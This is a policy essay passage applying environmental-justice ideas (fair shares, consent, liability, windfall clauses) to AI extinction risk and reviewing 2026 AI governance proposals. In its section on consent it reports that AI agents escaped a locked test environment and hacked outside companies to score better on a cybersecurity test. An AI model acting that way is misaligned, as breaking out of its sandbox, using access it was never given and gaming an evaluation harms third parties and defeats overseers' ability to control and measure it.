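### Climate change as a shared risk

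Climate change is closer to AI in scale because it affects everyone, but poorer people cause less of it and tend to be more vulnerable to it. Natalie Jones reports that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 52 per cent of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015 and the poorest half 7 per cent, while the countries most vulnerable to the damage tend to be poorer. Nobody can show a similar pattern of exposure for extinction caused by AI. For catastrophes that some people survive, an essay from the AI Now Institute argues that people who discuss AI's existential risk pay too little attention to unequal exposure and vulnerability between North and South.

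Responsibility is easier to trace for AI risk than for climate change. Natalie Jones criticises writers who describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices, because this hides who emitted most. But billions of people do burn some fossil fuel, while only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so the Malawian farmer has contributed almost nothing to AI risk.

Precautions can be unfair too. Some hydroelectric dams displaced poor communities, and using crops for fuel raised food prices. A pause in AI development could deprive sick people of a treatment, or leave the countries that already have powerful models further ahead. Anyone who proposes a pause on grounds of justice needs to say who would be harmed by it. Jones also thinks rich countries' refusal to discuss fairness helped cause thirty years of disagreement over climate policy, which is a practical reason to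 raise fairness early in debates about AI.

### Which standards carry over

| Standard | If everyone would die | If some people would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Burden-benefit disparity | Applies | Applies |
| Cumulative burden | Applies to the combined risk | Applies, including people's vulnerability |
| Reducing the hazard at source | Applies | Applies |
| Exposure disparity and disparate impact | Do not apply | Apply |
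| Fair share | Does not apply | Applies to protection, not to sites |
| Discriminatory siting and efficient location | Do not apply | Apply only if the hazard starts in a particular place |

The idea of cumulative burden applies well to AI, because judging models one at a time misses their combined risk, just as judging factories one at a time misses their combined burden. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2 per cent chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Häggström points out that if each company treated 2 per cent as acceptable for each new model, the risks would accumulate. If the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would pass 50 per cent at the 35th release. Any limit on acceptable risk therefore has to cover all the models together.

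Disparate impact still works as a moral test for uneven catastrophes, but not as a legal one in the United States, because American law does not protect people in other countries from a private company's risks. The fair share standard has to change more. Governments can distribute vaccines, protective equipment and laboratories, but they cannot distribute a pathogen the way they distribute transfer stations. In the second case, a fair plan would bring group B's risk down towards group A's, and the first vaccine doses might have to go to the country least able to pay for them.

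## Consent, participation and compensation for AI risk

However AI risk is distributed, the people exposed to it can ask who decided to take it, whether they agreed to it, and who will pay if something goes wrong. Environmental campaigners raise the same questions of participation, consent and compensation when they fight a landfill.

### Who speaks for the people exposed

The United Nations is the closest thing to a forum for everyone. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No more than two panel members can come from the same country, which keeps the United States and China from dominating the panel. However, the members serve as individual experts rather than as delegates of their countries, and their yearly report can inform policy but not recommend it. The Assembly appointed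 them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voting against.

Every government can speak at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot bind a company or a country. It resembles the hearings in Kings County, except that the companies making the decisions have no duty to attend. Governments have also held AI summits since 2023, and the host of each summit decides whom to invite. Three of the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first summit, in Britain, were African. India hosted the first summit in the Global South in February 2026. The summits' declarations are voluntary, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the one from Paris in 2025.

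The rules that companies follow come mainly from a few powerful governments. Sahebi and Formosa borrow the legal scholar Anu Bradford's distinction between a market-led American approach, a rights-based European one and a state-run Chinese one. They argue that the dominance of these three powers undermines other countries' sovereignty. A strict European rule may protect people in Kenya at no cost to Kenya, which is a good reason to welcome strict rules. But Kenya still has no way to get a rule that Europe does not need, such as a requirement to test models' safety in Swahili.

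Recognition also matters in how companies make their models safe. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer, and investigators found low wages and harassment at the company that employed such workers. Recognising these workers would mean treating them as people who know something about AI safety, not just as cheap labour.

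Sahebi and Formosa suggest requiring companies to assess how a system affects people's basic capabilities before deploying it. They also want global standards for data workers' pay and mental health support, and international programmes to share AI's benefits. These measures would mostly improve distribution rather than participation. For example, a company in California could accurately assess a model's effects on Malawi without asking anyone there.

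### What agreeing to AI risk could mean

A rule for AI modelled on the Basel Convention's consent procedure would require a company's home government to notify other governments and get their written agreement before the company trained or released a model above some level of ability. The notice would include test results, the main risks and the planned safeguards. Notice would have to come before training because a model can do damage before its release. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test.

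Governments already receive some notice. OpenAI reported that incident to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The United States and China have also taken steps to set up an incident hotline. Both kinds of notice come after something has gone wrong and go to governments that are already powerful.

Notifying a government in advance is also different from asking for its consent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed American framework under which a federal testing office would evaluate models before release. The office could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under the Basel Convention, by contrast, a shipment cannot go ahead if the importing country does not respond.

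The main objection to requiring everyone's consent is that a single person could veto any AI model. Giving the veto to governments instead helps only a little. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing a model worth having, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 14 per cent. A government could also threaten to refuse unless it was paid. And if one country blocked a model that would have produced better medicines, it would be deciding for everyone else, which is what the exposed countries complain about now.

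In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test that avoids the veto. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by road or eat food that came by road, and they can endanger drivers when they drive. A farmer in Malawi who has never used AI gets little from the risks that Californian companies take, and imposes no similar risk on them. AI probably fails Hansson's test now, but it could pass if the farmer gained enough from it.

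A more common reply is that representatives can consent for the people they represent, as parliaments do when they approve airports. This is a good answer to the veto objection, but it doesn't cover people outside the representatives' country. Congress could consent to a model trained in California on behalf of Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people, but not on behalf of everyone else.

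Governments could instead require approval from, for instance, two-thirds of countries, together holding two-thirds of the world's people, before anyone trains a model above an agreed level of risk. This would prevent any single country from blocking a model and any small group of rich countries from approving one. India and China could still block a model together, since they have about 35 per cent of the world's people. But the countries that lead in AI have little reason to accept such a rule, and some governments would sell their votes, much as Guinea-Bissau once agreed to take toxic waste for a fee.

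Among current proposals, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, comes closest to including a consent condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the statement. The statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how to measure agreement. A poll of Americans would have the same problem as Congress.

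### Paying for a harm that nobody may survive

Any compensation for the risk of human extinction has to come beforehand, because afterward nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The threat of having to pay would not deter a company either, since it would already have lost everything in the accident.

Full payment in advance is impossible unless the risk is very small. American agencies value a 1 per cent risk of death at about $100,000, so compensating 8.2 billion people for that risk would cost $820 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. If the risk were one in 100,000, each person would get $100 and the total would be $820 billion. Valuing poor people's lives at less would reduce the total, but that is the mistake in the Summers memo. Compensation therefore cannot make up for a risk anywhere near the median estimate of 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023.

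Companies and governments could also compensate people in advance by protecting them. Anthropic (2026) recommends public and private investment that would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out. Such protection would help only with catastrophes that some people could survive, and it would be fair to people in poorer countries only if it reached them.

Liability can plausibly make companies careful about accidents they could afford to pay for, but it is a weaker incentive when the damage could exceed what a company is worth. According to Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" and have good commercial reasons to be careful. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected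 damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society as a whole would be better off if it did.

Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. American law requires nuclear operators to buy about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care whether the others are safe, which would be useful in AI, where companies race each other. But the law also caps what operators owe, so victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

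In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts could add punitive damages for the uninsurable risks it took. Suppose a careless practice has a one in ten chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. Because a court could collect that only in the one case in ten when the small accident happened, it would have to add $1 billion to the damages. The idea is clever because the company pays before a catastrophe that might leave no one to compensate. However, a court would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, and here they would be a hundred times as large.

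AI companies could also reduce the burden-benefit disparity by sharing unusually large profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level. In one of their examples, it gives 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent. If world output were $120 trillion a year, a company that earned $2.4 trillion would give away about $251 billion, or $31 per person worldwide. Such a promise costs little now, which may make it easier to get. But it pays out only if AI succeeds, so it does not compensate anyone for harm.

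### Which payer each principle picks

| | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Most, because they create the risk | Much, if they profit | Much, if they have the cash |
| Investors | Some, because they fund the work | Much, through rising share prices | Much, because most shares belong to the rich |
| Users | Very little each | A little each | Depends on the user |
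| Rich states | Some, if they allow or fund the work | Some, through taxes and military uses | Most |

The three principles conflicted at the contaminated site, but they conflict less for AI risk because the companies creating the risk still exist and their investors are mostly wealthy. Users are the hardest group to charge fairly, because a fee on every chatbot would fall on the Nigerian pupils who practised English with one as well as on rich companies. Investors are hard to charge because shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, and those who sell before an accident keep their gains. An annual tax on those gains would collect money that a lawsuit could not.

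Responsibility for AI is more concentrated than responsibility for climate change. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide between 1751 and 2017, according to Jones, but it had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI identified in 2025. The UN climate convention requires developed countries to take the lead. The case for a similar rule is stronger for AI, although states that host AI companies should pay more than rich states that host none.

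### Proposals from 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The tools would reduce risk only if governments or companies used them. The signatories asked for an international effort but addressed only the US government.

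In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that under the plan a government agency could stop a company from training a model inside its own laboratory. That is the closest any of these proposals comes to a power to refuse consent. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules, and does not think obeying the law should protect companies from lawsuits.

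The plan could reduce risk considerably if Congress passed it, but it would give a say mainly to Americans. In September, Amodei had called for democracies to coordinate with one another and, where possible, with authoritarian governments. It is unclear how a poor democracy with no AI companies would influence the result. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

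On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is a demand for participation, but they did not propose a way for society to decide.

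The fourth proposal is already in use. Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. Amodei compares them to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which these evaluators can't do. Sacks disputes METR's independence, citing what he describes as close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic said in October that it can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Outside evaluators are therefore most useful for finding out what is happening. The public could use their reports to demand a say, but the evaluators don't represent the public.

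| Proposal | Reduces risk? | Shares benefits? | Gives exposed people a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Only if someone uses the tools | No | No |
| Amodei's outline | Yes, if it becomes law | No | Some, mainly for Americans |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Only if companies agree and comply | No | In principle, but with no method |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Some | No | No, but they provide information |

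None of the four plans shares benefits. Anthropic separately proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would help people whose jobs AI disrupts in a country that can afford the programmes, but they would not reach a farmer in Malawi. A company that wanted to meet the environmental justice standard could add a windfall clause and protective equipment for poorer countries to any of these plans without slowing its work.

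### The cost of delay and the claims of governments

Opponents of stricter rules argue that delay also harms the poor. If future AI medicine would save 1,000 lives a day in poor countries, and a six-week delay in training postponed all of it by six weeks, 42,000 more people would die. The delay would still save more lives than that on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 200,000. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, perhaps because a competitor abroad caught up, nothing would offset those deaths. The argument therefore depends on whether a delay makes AI safer, and a company that asks for one should explain how it will use the time.

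Poor people may also lose less than the example implies. A rule that slowed the training of the most advanced systems would not have to slow the spread of existing ones, such as those that already help Nairobi's clinics and India's farmers.

The other objection is that national governments already represent their citizens, so nobody needs a new way to consent. This objection is strongest for Americans, who can vote for legislators who will regulate AI. The legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws have used their position to press AI companies to slow down together, in a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states may have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that making AI safe was the job of companies, not Congress, Hendrix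 reports. If Americans keep electing legislators who hold that view, one could argue that they have accepted the risk. Malawians have had no vote on it, and their government has no power to stop a company from training a model in California.
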